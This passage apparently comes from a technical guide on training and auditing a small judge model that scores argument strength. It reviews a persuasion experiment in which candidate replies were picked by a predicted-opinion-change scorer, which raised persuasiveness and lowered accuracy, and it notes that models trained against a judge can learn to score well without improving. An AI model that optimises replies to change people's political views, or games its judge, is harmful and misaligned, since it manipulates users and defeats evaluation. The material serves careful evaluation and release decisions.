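The reward-model experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues is the best evidence that selecting replies by predicted persuasiveness can work on people. A reward model scores outputs so that software can select or reinforce the best ones. Theirs was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations about 707 political issues to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At every turn, the arguing model wrote 12 possible replies in one study and 20 in another, and the person saw the reply with the highest predicted opinion change.

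They tested this on new participants with two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. Selection added 2.32 points of persuasion to a baseline of 7.3. It raised the smaller model from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the two models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

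The gains were much smaller for closed models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, averaging 0.63 points. One possible reason is that these models' candidate replies were more alike, so the scorer had less variety to choose from.

With the Llama models, selection also lowered the share of accurate claims, which the scorer did not measure, by 2.22 points. It added about one checkable claim per conversation. Across the experiments, more persuasive models and prompts tended to produce more claims. False claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling the larger Llama to invent information made it no more persuasive.

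This scorer was trained on real changes of opinion, and it was neither small nor open, so its success is weak evidence of how well a nine-billion-parameter model trained to copy a frontier judge's scores would do.

Even when a judge is only used to pick the best of several candidates, its score for the chosen one is too high on average. Suppose the judge's scores and people's true opinions of a writer's candidates both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and correlate at 0.6. The highest-scoring of 12 candidates is then on average 1.63 points above the mean by the judge's score, but only 0.6 × 1.63 = 0.98 points above it in people's opinion. The correlation may well be lower, because candidates by one writer on one topic are alike. At 0.3, the real gain is 0.49 points, less than a third of the gain in the judge's score.

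Models trained against a judge can learn to score well without getting better. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's agreement on an ordinary test did not reliably predict whether this would happen.

The original 400 human ratings can't correct these scores, because they were given to arguments that hadn't been selected. Scores from another frontier judge aren't enough either, because it may make the same mistakes that the selection favoured. The researcher needs new ratings from people who see selected and unselected arguments mixed, without labels. Collecting three ratings each for 200 selected arguments and 200 random candidates costs $600 and gives the difference between the groups to within about 0.4 points. Someone should also check the facts in both groups of arguments.

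### Releasing the weights

The main reason to publish the judge's weights is to let others check the results. They can rerun the 100,000 scores, look for writers the judge favours and apply the same measure to new models once the frontier judge is no longer available. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their scorer through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so outsiders can't download it. They published aggregated data and code but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy.

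The main reason not to release the judge's weights is that anyone who has them can use the judge to select more persuasive text, with no provider to notice or refuse. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the research, reports little evidence so far of malicious persuasion by AI at scale. But AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* calls for careful thought about any optimisation that might affect influence or truthfulness.

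Releasing the example project's judge probably adds little risk. The judge rates argument strength, and models have been poor at predicting belief change. Anyone can already ask an open-weight model to pick the best of several arguments. If people also rate the choices of the untrained Qwen3.5 9B, the test with 200 selected and 200 random arguments can show whether the new judge picks noticeably better ones. If it does not, release adds little danger. A scorer trained on thousands of real changes of opinion deserves more caution, and its makers could give access only to named researchers instead of releasing it openly.

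Releasing the judge's weights also shortens its useful life, because someone may then train a writer against it, either on purpose or by including the judge in a larger training set-up. The frontier provider's terms may prohibit release, since some terms allow training a classifier but not distributing it.

### An audit schedule

A standard check uses 300 new arguments scored by a frontier model and another 100 with three human ratings each, all drawn at random from the texts in question. It costs about $160, more than twice as much as scoring 100,000 arguments with the small judge.

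| Trigger | What to check | What stops use |
|---|---|---|
| New writer or new version | Standard check on its arguments | The gap between judge and people differs by more than 0.35 points from the gap for the old writers |
| New topic area | Standard check, over at least 30 topics | Differences from the frontier judge typically exceed 0.8 points |
| Much longer texts, or conversations | 400 new human-rated texts and all the original pass marks | Any failure, until a retrained judge passes |
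| New frontier judge | Its scores for the 3,000 training arguments | Shifts between writers exceed 0.15 points: stop mixing old and new scores |
| Selection or training with the judge | Human ratings of 200 selected and 200 random arguments | The interval for people's preference includes zero, or accuracy falls noticeably |
| New software or hardware | 50 stored arguments | Any score moves by more than 0.1 points |
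| Another 100,000 texts, or six months | Standard check across all writers | Either limit from the first two rows |

The 0.35-point figure is the margin of error when comparing 100 new human-rated arguments with the original 400. The 0.8-point figure corresponds to the earlier pass mark of a 0.85 correlation with the frontier judge when scores have a standard deviation of 1.5. The researcher doesn't need to stop for a smaller shift relative to the frontier judge, because they can correct the writer's average.

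Frequent checks produce false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of failing by luck, ten independent checks have a 40% chance of at least one failure. After a first failure, the researcher should temporarily stop using the affected scores and draw a second sample of the same size. If the combined samples still fail, the frontier judge or people should score the affected texts until a retrained judge passes the check on new ratings.
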